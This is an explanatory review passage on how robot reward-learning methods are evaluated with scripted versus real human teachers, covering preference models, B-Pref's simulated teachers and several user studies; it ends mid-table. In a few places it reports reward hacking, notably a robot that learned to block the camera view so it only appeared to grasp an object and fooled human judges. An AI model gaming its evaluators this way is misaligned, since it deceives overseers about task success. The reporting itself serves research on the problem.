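# Simulated and real human teachers in the evaluation of robot reward learning

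## How robots learn rewards from people, and how such learning is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it currently observes. A reward function gives each action a number, and training changes the policy to maximise the total. The reward function for walking forward can be little more than the robot's measured speed, but nobody knows quite how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A rough attempt is risky because the robot will learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if the designer never intended it.

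Reward learning infers a reward function from human feedback, most often from choices between two short clips of behaviour, so nobody has to write the function by hand. But every test of a new method needs a teacher who will answer hundreds or thousands of questions, and people are slow, cost money and disagree with one another. Most researchers therefore test with a simulated teacher, which is any program that gives feedback in place of a person. In most instances, it is not known whether their results hold for real people. Nine cases give partial answers. In these, researchers relied on a simulated teacher or on a small or remote human study, or checked a simulated teacher against people.

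### The loop

Much current work builds on a procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied to simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

1. The robot acts under its current policy, which at the start is random.
2. The software picks two segments from the recording and shows them to the teacher. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, between one and two seconds long in these experiments.
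3. The teacher says which segment is better, or that they are equal. That answer is a preference label. If the teacher cannot compare the two, the software drops the pair.
4. The software fits a reward model, a neural network that gives every moment of behaviour a number, so that the preferred segments tend to get the higher totals.
5. The policy trains on those numbers as if they were the real reward. Its behaviour changes, and the loop begins again with fresh segments.

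The steps run in parallel, so the robot does not have to wait for the teacher's answers. The contractors who served as teachers took three to five seconds per answer on average, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. In the best-known result, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a one-legged simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers. Giving those answers took a person less than an hour, while the policy practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. Writing a reward function for the same trick took the researchers two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

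Repeating the loop throughout training affects what the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the answers at the beginning, the agent that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Repetition also makes the method harder to test, because each question depends on what the robot learned from earlier answers. Recorded human answers cannot fully replace the teacher, because a policy that learns differently will produce segments that nobody has judged.

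### From answers to a reward

Step 4 needs an assumption about how a teacher's answers relate to rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system that chess players use. Let R_A and R_B be the total rewards of segments A and B. The chance that the teacher prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher reward. If A's reward is higher by 1, a teacher with β = 1 picks A with probability 0.73, so about one answer in four is wrong. With β = 5 the probability is 0.993, or fewer than one error in a hundred. At β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and as β goes to infinity the errors disappear. Even at β = 5, a difference of only 0.1 gives a probability of 0.62, so the teachers in this model make mistakes mostly when the two rewards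 are close.

The software fits the reward model to the teacher's answers. For each answer, the network assigns rewards to the options, the formula converts those rewards into a probability for the option the teacher chose, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the network rates A higher than B by 1 (with β = 1), the penalty is 0.31 if the teacher chose A and 1.31 if the teacher chose B. The software adjusts the network until the total penalty over hundreds of answers is small.

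Only the product of β and the reward lead enters the formula, so a careful teacher with mild preferences and an erratic teacher with strong ones can give answers with exactly the same probabilities. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) therefore note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β for a person requires a calibration reward, meaning a task on which the researcher already knows what the person is trying to maximise. In the model, errors also vanish when one segment is far better than the other, but real teachers sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95%.

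Besides making comparisons, a teacher can rate a single segment on a scale, demonstrate the task, or correct the robot by improving on what it has just done. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) add descriptions, which are judgements about features of behaviour in general, and generate all these types of feedback with a program. Comparisons stay popular because people find it easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. However, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, each comparison carries little information.

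### Testing against a reward that already exists

Testing a new method with a real teacher is costly, and it also leaves the researcher nothing to check the result against, because the reward the method is trying to recover is in the teacher's head. In *B-Pref*, a test suite with simulated teachers, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason for using tasks that already have a hand-written scoring function. Typical tasks are making a simulated two-legged robot walk and making a robot arm press a button.

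That function is the benchmark reward. During training, the researcher hides it from the learner but gives it to a scripted teacher, a simulated teacher that uses it to compute answers. In the simplest version, the teacher adds up the reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. A scripted teacher that never errs is called an oracle. After training, the researcher uses the same function to measure how well the finished policy performs.

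Raw totals differ wildly between tasks, so Lee and colleagues divide by a reference:

normalized return = average return of the policy trained on feedback / average return of a policy trained directly on the benchmark reward

If the policy trained from answers earns 600 and the one trained on the reward itself earns 800, the normalized return is 0.75. For robot-arm tasks, they report the success rate instead. A value of 1 means that both policies did equally well, and higher values are possible. With 1,400 oracle answers per task, Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results on their simulated robots than they did by training directly on the reward. They attribute this to the learned reward giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes it easier to train on.

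Testing with a scripted teacher is fast and repeatable, and it is still common. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing better questions and guiding the robot's exploration, used one on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening doors and windows, specifically to speed up evaluation. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several objectives at once, added a check with human teachers. These were the paper's own authors, who each gave 200 answers in under thirty minutes. Because they knew both the task and the method, the paper presents the check only as a demonstration of feasibility.

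The drawback of using one function for both jobs is that a scripted teacher's answers necessarily agree with the final score, while a person's may not. For example, the standard walking tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people cannot see torques in a video clip, so a reward that included it would represent human preferences poorly. A scripted teacher using the original reward would still have counted the penalty.

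The mismatch can also make human feedback more useful than the oracle's. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, contractors were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the policy trained on their answers clearly outperformed the one trained on the oracle's. This result suggests that a scripted set-up does not always mark an upper limit on performance, although *SENIOR* describes its own that way.

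### Score, order and failures

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warned that results with simulated oracles can differ from results with human users, and asked for more work on what makes human feedback different. A test with a simulated teacher might correctly predict any of three things about a test with real teachers: the score a method will reach, the order in which several methods will rank, or the ways in which a method will fail. The second is called ranking preservation, and it means that the method that wins with the simulated teacher also wins with people. A test can get one of these right and another wrong, so each of the nine cases has to be judged on all three.

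Early evidence on whether simulated teachers predict the scores robots reach with human teachers was fairly encouraging. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as oracle answers to equally efficient, except on Ant. But each human result came from a single training run, while the oracle results averaged five, and on two of the eight tasks the human was one of the paper's authors. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more recent comparison. Its method averaged 78.6 over seven datasets with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels, so the scripted teacher predicted the average fairly well. It was sometimes less accurate on individual datasets. With human labels, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking dataset and rose from 105.7 to 109.3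 on a hopping dataset. Because the comparison covers a single method, it provides no evidence about whether methods would rank in the same order with both kinds of teacher.

A test with a scripted teacher can closely predict each method's score with people and still rank the methods wrongly. Suppose two methods score 84 and 80 with a scripted teacher, and 80 and 82 with people. Neither score moves by more than four points, yet a researcher who relied on the scripted test would pick the wrong method. If both methods instead scored thirty points lower with people, the scripted scores would be useless as forecasts but would still identify the better method. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which deals with simulated tests of robot policies, defends rank measures because choosing a policy is often a relative decision, so the order can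 be useful even when the success rates are off. That is a fair argument for someone choosing between methods, but it helps much less in deciding whether the best of them is good enough to use.

Researchers have measured this gap more clearly in a related problem, where they simulate the robot's surroundings instead of its teacher. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in simulated scenes and on a real robot. In eight of nine comparisons, the same policy did better in both settings, but the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by about 31 percentage points on average. In the one comparison where the order reversed, the real robot succeeded 40% of the time with one policy and 35% with the other, a difference that could be noise, while the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%.

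The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested robot policies in video from a generative model instead of a real scene and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulation ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. By watching the generated videos, the team also found a recurring fault in its strongest policy that a success rate or ranking would not show. When told to handle an unfamiliar object, the robot often reached for a familiar one nearby, such as a banana instead of a pink brush.

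Simulated teachers seem most likely to mislead researchers about failures, since some failures happen only when a person is judging the robot. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the human judges approved. A scripted teacher that reads the object's position from the simulator doesn't rely on the camera view, so a test with one would never have revealed the problem. The researchers fixed it by drawing thick lines in the scene to help people judge depth. Something similar may have happened in the video game Q*bert, where the method of Christiano and colleagues failed to get past the first level with human answers. They suspect that the short clips confused people, a problem that wouldn't affect an oracle that reads the score.

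The same separation appears outside robotics. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six programs that play the user in tests of AI agents that build things like web apps and documents. The comparison used 351 sessions with real users. The simulator that best reproduced the reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the users. They also instructed a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of the three existing sets of quality checks they tried detected the bias.

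## Scripted teachers, from perfect oracles to programmed mistakes

On each of their eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained one policy on 700 answers from a person and others on 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from an oracle. Comparing these policies shows roughly how many oracle answers are as useful as 700 human ones. In the worst human result across the eight tasks, 700 human answers produced a policy about as good as 350 oracle answers did, making the person half as efficient as the oracle.

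With only one human run per task, an accident can be mistaken for a difference between people and oracles. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule and the robot's progress became irregular.

The contractors also worked from written rules. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height only to break ties. The experiment therefore tested how well people apply someone else's criterion, and is weaker evidence about people who judge by their own idea of good walking.

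On seven Atari games, policies trained on 5,500 human answers per game mostly did as well as policies trained on the same number of oracle answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as policies trained on 40% fewer oracle answers. The paper suggests several causes for the shortfall, including labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling that left too many answers on a narrow part of the game. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own reward. An agent that moves at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom earns any reward from the game, but people gave credit for any progress towards passing.

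Christiano and colleagues used only oracle answers to test which parts of their method mattered. Their conclusions about its design therefore depended on a teacher that never errs, even though their paper introduced human feedback to this kind of training. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because they considered the assumption of an error-free teacher unrealistic.

### How B-Pref makes a teacher err

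B-Pref generates all its teachers from one procedure, SimTeacher, with five adjustable numbers. Given two segments, SimTeacher works through these steps:

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a skip threshold, it drops the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a segment at random, with probabilities from a version of the Bradley–Terry model.
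4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε, to imitate a slip of the finger.

The formula in step 3 is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S_A − S_B))), where S_A = Σ γ^(H−t) r_A(t)

Here H is the number of steps in a segment, r_A(t) is the benchmark reward that segment A earns at step t, and S_B is the same sum for segment B. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, then γ², and so on. When γ is below 1, the teacher is myopic, judging a segment mostly by how it ends. When γ = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

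Suppose segment A earns rewards of 0, 0 and 3 over three steps, and segment B earns 2, 2 and 0. The oracle adds up each segment's rewards and prefers B, by 4 to 3. A myopic teacher with γ = 0.5 gives the steps weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A still scores 3, but B scores 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5, so this teacher prefers A. Its error is systematic, so it would give the same answer every time.

B-Pref's six standard teachers each change at most one thing about the oracle. The table shows how they would answer the same question.

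| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Answer for A (0, 0, 3) and B (2, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always B |
| Stoc | β = 1 instead of infinity | B 73% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | B 90% of the time |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | No answer if the threshold is above 4, otherwise B |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | A tie if the threshold is above 1, otherwise B |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Always B, by 3.42 to 3 |

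The myopic teacher agrees with the oracle here because a discount of 0.9 is mild over three steps. Its choice would change only if the discount γ fell below about 0.82. But B-Pref's walking tasks use segments of 50 steps. At that length, a discount of 0.9 puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps and almost none on the first.

Stoc, like any teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry model, errs mainly on close comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that reuses these teachers, points out that Mistake is equally likely to err on easy and hard ones. If one robot walks and the other lies on its back, Mistake still chooses the fallen robot one time in ten, and no reward function can account for both that answer and the correct ones.

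Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for Skip and Equal at a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment, because reward scales differ between tasks. The thresholds therefore rise as the policy improves. If a policy earns 800 over an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 40, and the threshold is 4. Stoc has no such adjustment and uses β = 1 on every task. It picks the wrong segment 27% of the time when the two rewards differ by 1, and almost never when they differ by 10, so its error rate depends on the scale of the benchmark reward.

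Lee and colleagues chose all these values by hand. They say that each flaw alone may not match real behaviour and that other researchers could combine several in one teacher.

### What happened to the methods

B-Pref has two walking tasks, with a two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged robot (Quadruped), and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The learner receives the positions and movements of the robot's parts instead of camera images. Lee and colleagues average the normalized returns and success rates over the middle half of ten runs, so that a few outliers do not distort the comparison.

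Lee and colleagues compared two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer training algorithm. PEBBLE, which three of B-Pref's four authors had developed, reuses the robot's earlier experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. In both methods, the robot tried out varied movements before the teacher answered any questions.

PEBBLE did better on most of the tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never give a wrong answer, and both often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Stoc follows the formula that both methods assume when they fit a reward, so the poor results with Stoc probably reflect the amount of noise more than a wrong assumption about the teacher. Wrong assumptions about β do cause problems, which the next section covers. Lee and colleagues also tried the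 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues had used, but it helped very little.

On Quadruped, policies trained with Skip or Equal did better than those trained with the oracle. The oracle must choose a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the learner then treats a trivial difference as a real preference. A teacher who can say "equal" or decline to answer avoids this. So the oracle is not necessarily the most useful teacher, even when the benchmark reward decides the final score.

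The experiments on choosing questions also used Quadruped, with PEBBLE. The simplest approach picks pairs of segments at random. Uncertainty-based selection picks pairs on which several reward models disagree, or on which one model's prediction is close to 50–50. Coverage-based selection picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another. Uncertainty-based selection worked best. Coverage-based selection did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. With the Equal teacher, uncertainty-based selection led to more ties than the other approaches but still produced better policies.

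This advice may not carry over to people. Christiano and colleagues had already found that selection by disagreement worsened results on some of their tasks, even with an oracle. Questions selected this way may also confuse people, in which case the software would be collecting answers where they are least reliable. The Equal teacher can't reveal this problem because it recognises every near-tie exactly.

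Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of the questions, asking more early in training, more late, or the same number throughout. The timing made little difference on most tasks. They tested this only with the oracle, whose answers do not get worse as training goes on.

### The case for scripts

Replacing these teachers with people would have required an enormous amount of human work. PEBBLE's robot-arm runs used budgets of 10,000 or 20,000 answers each. With six teachers and ten runs per teacher, even the smaller budget comes to 600,000 answers to test one method on one task. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano's contractors needed, this would take between 500 and 830 hours.

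In practice, the alternative to a scripted teacher is usually a study with very few people. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that such studies lead to false conclusions through chance. In TAMER, a person marks each of the robot's actions as good or bad. They replaced the person with an agent already fully trained on the task, and could set how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was random. This let them check whether their improvement to TAMER still helped when feedback was rarer and worse.

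Scripts also make comparisons fair, because two methods can face exactly the same teacher. With human teachers, one method may get a careful participant and the other a careless one. A script can also isolate a single flaw. If a person is short-sighted, tired and careless at once, a researcher can't tell which flaw caused a poor result. With B-Pref, a researcher can vary the teacher's short-sightedness by changing γ alone.

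Even critics accept much of this. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) say that synthetic feedback should be a core part of any evaluation because it allows many cheap, consistent experiments, but they complain that researchers often evaluate with synthetic feedback alone.

### What scripts leave out

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list many human traits that scripted teachers normally lack. People get tired, so their later answers may be worse. They misunderstand what the robot is supposed to do. Some take seconds to answer and others minutes. People may favour whichever clip they saw first or last, or press the same button over and over to finish sooner. Paid workers have different reasons to be careful than researchers labelling clips for their own project.

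People disagree with one another too. The paper cites a study of language tasks in which hired workers agreed with the researchers on only 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of judgements about summaries. The researchers agreed among themselves on only 60% of a small subset, so poor work by the hired workers doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Language tasks often have no clear right answer, so judging whether a robot has opened a door may well be easier.

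B-Pref could imitate some of these flaws with small changes. An ε that rises during the session could represent fatigue, and a teacher with the wrong reward function could represent a misunderstanding. The standard Mistake teacher does neither. Its errors are independent of one another, so asking it the same question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce its error rate from 10% to about 3%. A person who has misunderstood the task will give the same wrong answer all three times, so repeating the question won't correct the error.

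It is also unclear whether 10% is the right error rate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which proposes a method for learning from unreliable labels, puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25%, but takes that figure from studies of language models. For robot data, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the benchmark reward in 60% and 55% of pairs on two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. The paper treats these contradictions as noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time, so some of the labellers may have been judging by a different standard.

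How much these omissions matter also depends on the task. When *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaced its scripted teacher with four people from outside robotics, the door-opening score went from 84.0 to 85.6 and the drawer-opening score from 71.2 to 70.4. Both changes are well within the variation between training runs. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the effect of fatigue in this kind of training. Their list is good evidence that scripts leave things out, but it doesn't show how much any one omission would change a result.

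### Errors that depend on what the teacher sees

Since B-Pref, researchers have proposed more elaborate teachers. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that human errors are unlikely to fall evenly over all questions. Two clips may look almost identical, or the detail that separates them may be hard to see, such as a ball partly hidden behind a goal. They therefore replace the constant ε with a function N(A, B), which gives the chance of a wrong answer for each particular pair. They tried several versions:

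- Similarity noise puts the errors on pairs of segments that are close together, either in the raw measurements or in a compressed description that a neural network produces.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the sizes of certain features differ between the segments. In these experiments the features were the torques at the robot's joints.
- Uncertainty noise puts the errors on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts nearly equal rewards.
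- Hybrid noise combines uncertainty with similarity or magnitude.

They also built an adversarial version, which they regard as purely hypothetical, to get past one particular error filter. They compared all of these with uniform noise, in which every answer is equally likely to be wrong, at error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The learner was RIME, a method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels.

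At 10% noise, policies ended with lower scores under structured errors than under uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight kinds of noise on three robots. But at 20%, the paper's table shows the same result in only 11 of 24. Each score is an average of only five runs, and scores often vary more between runs than between two kinds of noise. These results therefore don't show that structured errors are always worse.

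Where the errors fall can still more than double a policy's score. With 30% wrong answers on HalfCheetah, a running robot, the policy scored 473 under uniform noise and 182 when the errors fell where the reward model was uncertain. With 40% wrong answers on Walker, it scored 120 under uniform noise but 360 when the errors fell on pairs of segments with similar measurements. Li and colleagues explain that similar segments usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

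A test with a small vision-language model as the teacher gives a more extreme example. The task was to balance a rod on a cart, and the model answered 45.8% of the questions wrongly, which is close to guessing. The policy trained on its answers still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform errors at the same rate (scores nearer zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike. A single error rate isn't enough to describe a teacher, so matching a script's ε to the average human error rate might not make its results more accurate.

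The ranking of methods can also depend on where a researcher places the teacher's mistakes. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE and two later methods, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to detect wrong labels. Earlier tests with uniform noise had shown RIME to be superior, but here it failed to come first in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

It is still unknown which placement of errors resembles human mistakes. Li and colleagues set the error rates by hand, and in the similarity experiments they chose a distance threshold to produce the rate they wanted. They collected no human answers and leave it to future user studies to find out how often non-experts make such errors. People plausibly confuse similar clips, but these experiments do not test whether they do.

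### Populations with different tastes

All the teachers described so far have the same idea of good behaviour and differ only in how faithfully they report it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, script 30 users who want different things. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each group, so a manufacturer has only a handful of policies to check for safety.

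Each clip receives three scores between 0 and 1. For some robots these measure stability, keeping to one direction and keeping to a target speed, while for others they measure energy efficiency, stability and the regularity of the gait. Each user has three weights that add up to 1, and calls a clip good if the weighted score is above 0.5. If a clip scores 0.9 for stability and 0.2 for the other two features, a user who gives stability a weight of 0.8 scores it 0.76 and calls it good, while a user who gives stability a weight of 0.1 scores it 0.27 and calls it bad. Neither has made a mistake, so an error filter that changed either label would discard a real preference.

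Kim and colleagues then added B-Pref's flaws. For each label, the software picked one of the five kinds at random, following the suggestion to combine them. Some of the flaws changed because these users judge one clip at a time. For example, skipping became random missing data instead of a response to two poor clips. A milder setting altered 16% of the labels and a harsher one altered 28%.

With three or five groups and no noise, PREC gave users higher average satisfaction than the rival methods on all four robots, and the least satisfied 30% of users also did better. The pattern largely held when Kim and colleagues added noise. This is evidence that grouping can work when people differ in the way the script assumes. But Kim and colleagues chose the features, the distribution of weights, the cut-off of 0.5 and the noise settings, and they leave real human preferences to future work. Real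 users might care about something outside the three features, such as how noisy or threatening the robot seems, which no set of weights on those features could express.

### Predicting answers from the person

*CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead fitted a simulated teacher to human data. In the atrium of a university building, 46 people watched a simulated robot arm assemble nuts and prepare coffee. The robot paused every 30 actions for a rating on a five-point scale from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. Participants gave 4,655 ratings in total and completed a questionnaire about their education, experience with robots, trust in robots, teaching experience, teaching style and personality.

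Fang and colleagues estimated a reward function from expert demonstrations and compared it with participants' ratings. The correlation was 0.56, so people tended to give higher ratings when the estimated reward was higher. But when they reduced both the ratings and the reward to positive, neutral or negative, the average participant matched the reward only 52% of the time, and the best participant 74.5%. People with more robot experience matched it somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.25.

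They then trained a neural network to predict each rating. Given only the reward, it was right 32.6% of the time on the five-point scale, against 20% for random guessing. Adding the questionnaire answers raised accuracy to 55.8%. On a simpler version with only positive and negative ratings, adding the answers raised accuracy from 79.4% to 87.0%. The reward seems to be a good predictor of whether a person will approve, but a much weaker one of how strongly.

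The questionnaire did not help predict how long people took to answer. The model using only the reward explained 19% of the variation in delay, and adding the questionnaire reduced this to 2%. The pauses may also have made the delays unrepresentative, since a person watching a robot that keeps moving has to decide when to react as well as what to say.

CHARM's parameters come from people, unlike those of B-Pref, feature-dependent noise and the PREC population. However, Fang and colleagues split the test data by rating, not by participant. Each person gave about 100 ratings, so the network had usually seen around 90 of them before it predicted the rest. Each person's set of questionnaire answers is nearly unique, so the network could use it to identify participants and learn how generous or harsh each one was. That would raise its accuracy even if it learned nothing about how education or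 robot experience affects feedback in general. To find out whether CHARM can simulate new teachers, the researchers would need to hold out all the ratings of some participants and predict those. They would also need to train a robot on the predicted ratings and compare it with one trained on the real ones.

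## Teachers built from the learner's own model of people

Simulating a teacher and learning from one both require a model of how people turn a reward into answers, and many tests use the same model for both. The researcher picks a reward, generates answers from it with the Bradley–Terry model, and then fits a reward to those answers with the same formula. Often the researcher also uses the chosen reward to compute the final score.

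A simulated teacher is matched if it follows exactly the model of people that the learner assumes, and mismatched if it follows a different one. A test with a matched teacher is circular. It checks whether the software can infer the reward from answers generated by the model, but not whether people follow the model, because the experiment includes no answers from people.

Researchers sometimes use matched teachers alongside people. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which infers people's preferences about films and moral dilemmas, adds simulated participants to its human experiments and states that they follow the model behind its own inference procedure. Many papers on robots and games have no human experiment. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed published preference-learning methods, excluding work on language models, and recorded which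 ones had human teachers other than the authors. Fewer than half did, according to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). That paper tested its own method with eight people. Unlike the simulated teacher, they often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar benchmark rewards. Switching from simulated to human ratings still made only a small difference to the method's performance, so omitting a human experiment doesn't always hide a problem.

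### What a matched test can show

If the researcher knows which reward produced the answers, a bug in the code shows up as a failure to recover that reward. Repeating the test with more answers shows whether the estimate approaches the true reward, and how quickly. The researcher can also compare a method for choosing questions with choosing them at random. If the method doesn't help even when the model of the teacher is exactly right, there is little reason to try it on people.

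Failing a matched test is therefore more informative than passing one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that more matched data can't fix. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. If a researcher adds 2 points to every step, both segments in any question gain the same amount, so a Bradley–Terry teacher's answers don't change. But the robot now earns 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The answers fit both rewards equally well, and the learner can't tell which is right. The problem affects tasks whose length depends on what the robot does.

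### One answer and two values of β

A good result in a matched test can hide a serious error in the rationality coefficient β. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether segment A earns 1 more than segment B or 1 less, and the teacher answers that A is better. That answer is e^β times as probable if A earns more than if B does. The odds that A earns more therefore rise to e^5, or about 148 to 1, if the learner assumes β = 5, but only to about 2.7 to 1 if it assumes β = 1.

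Suppose the learner stops asking once it is 99% sure. If it assumes β = 5, it stops after one answer. A simulated teacher with the same β gives the wrong answer 0.7% of the time, so the simulated test shows an error rate of 0.7% from a single question. A person whose real β is 1 gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. The learner still stops after one question with 99.3% confidence, but it is now wrong forty times as often.

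A learner that assumed β = 1 would keep asking until one hypothesis was five answers ahead. With this person, that would take about 11 questions on average and bring the error rate back down to 0.7%. The wrong β therefore raises the error rate here by making the learner stop asking too soon.

A neural network that can rescale its rewards can compensate for a wrong β, because only the product of β and the rewards matters. This doesn't work for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of reward functions, because it can't rescale them. It also doesn't work for a learner that combines several kinds of feedback if people are more reliable at some kinds than at others, because a single rescaling can't correct β for every kind.

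### Literal and pedagogic robots

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) showed that a matched test can also rank robots differently from a test with people. They compared two robots that infer a reward from demonstrations. The literal robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task well, with some noise. The pedagogic robot assumes that the person is choosing actions to teach it.

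Suppose a robot doesn't know whether walking on grass is acceptable, and it sees a person take the pavement. The literal robot assumes that the person only wants to reach the goal. Such a person would take either route equally often if grass were acceptable, so the robot puts the odds that grass is forbidden at 2 to 1. The pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching and would have crossed the grass to show that it was acceptable, so it concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person wasn't trying to teach, this conclusion is much too strong.

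Milli and Dragan first derived a ranking for the four combinations of robot and teacher. The proof has three steps:

1. If the person teaches, the pedagogic robot's response is the best possible one, so it does at least as well as the literal robot.
2. If the robot is literal, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because the theory defines teaching as an improvement.
3. If the person doesn't teach, the literal robot's response is the best possible one.

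They then tested both robots on demonstrations that 60 crowd workers had given in an earlier study. The workers moved around a map of coloured tiles with a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the worker 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Workers earned two cents per point. In the literal condition, they earned points only for their own route. In the pedagogic condition, they also knew that another person would learn from the demonstration, and they received a bonus for that person's points. Each robot had to guess from a demonstration which of the eight reward functions applied.

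| Place | Predicted order | Order with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic robot, pedagogic teacher | Literal robot, pedagogic teacher |
| 2 | Literal robot, pedagogic teacher | Pedagogic robot, pedagogic teacher |
| 3 | Literal robot, literal teacher | Literal robot, literal teacher |
| 4 | Pedagogic robot, literal teacher | Pedagogic robot, literal teacher |

When Milli and Dragan generated demonstrations from the models themselves, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot with pedagogic teachers, as predicted. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data show only that the advantage found in simulation did not appear. The theory also correctly predicted that the pedagogic robot would do worse with literal people than the literal robot would with pedagogic people, and this difference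 was significant. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person will use the robot is safer with the literal one. The simulated test, in which the teachers match the robot's model, instead favours the pedagogic robot whenever people teach.

Earlier work had fitted the models' parameters to human demonstrations, but people varied in how closely they matched the models. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal condition, while the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those in the pedagogic condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest did not, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so the mixture explains only part of the result. People must have departed from the models in other ways that nobody had identified.

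A natural remedy is to give the pedagogic robot a model that predicts people better. Milli and Dragan tried this with a mixture of the two models, and the robot did no better. They also showed why a model can improve at predicting behaviour and get worse at inferring rewards. Suppose there are two possible rewards and three possible behaviours. Behaviour 1 occurs only under reward 1, behaviour 3 occurs only under reward 2, and behaviour 2 can occur under either. The data contain nine demonstrations:

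| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

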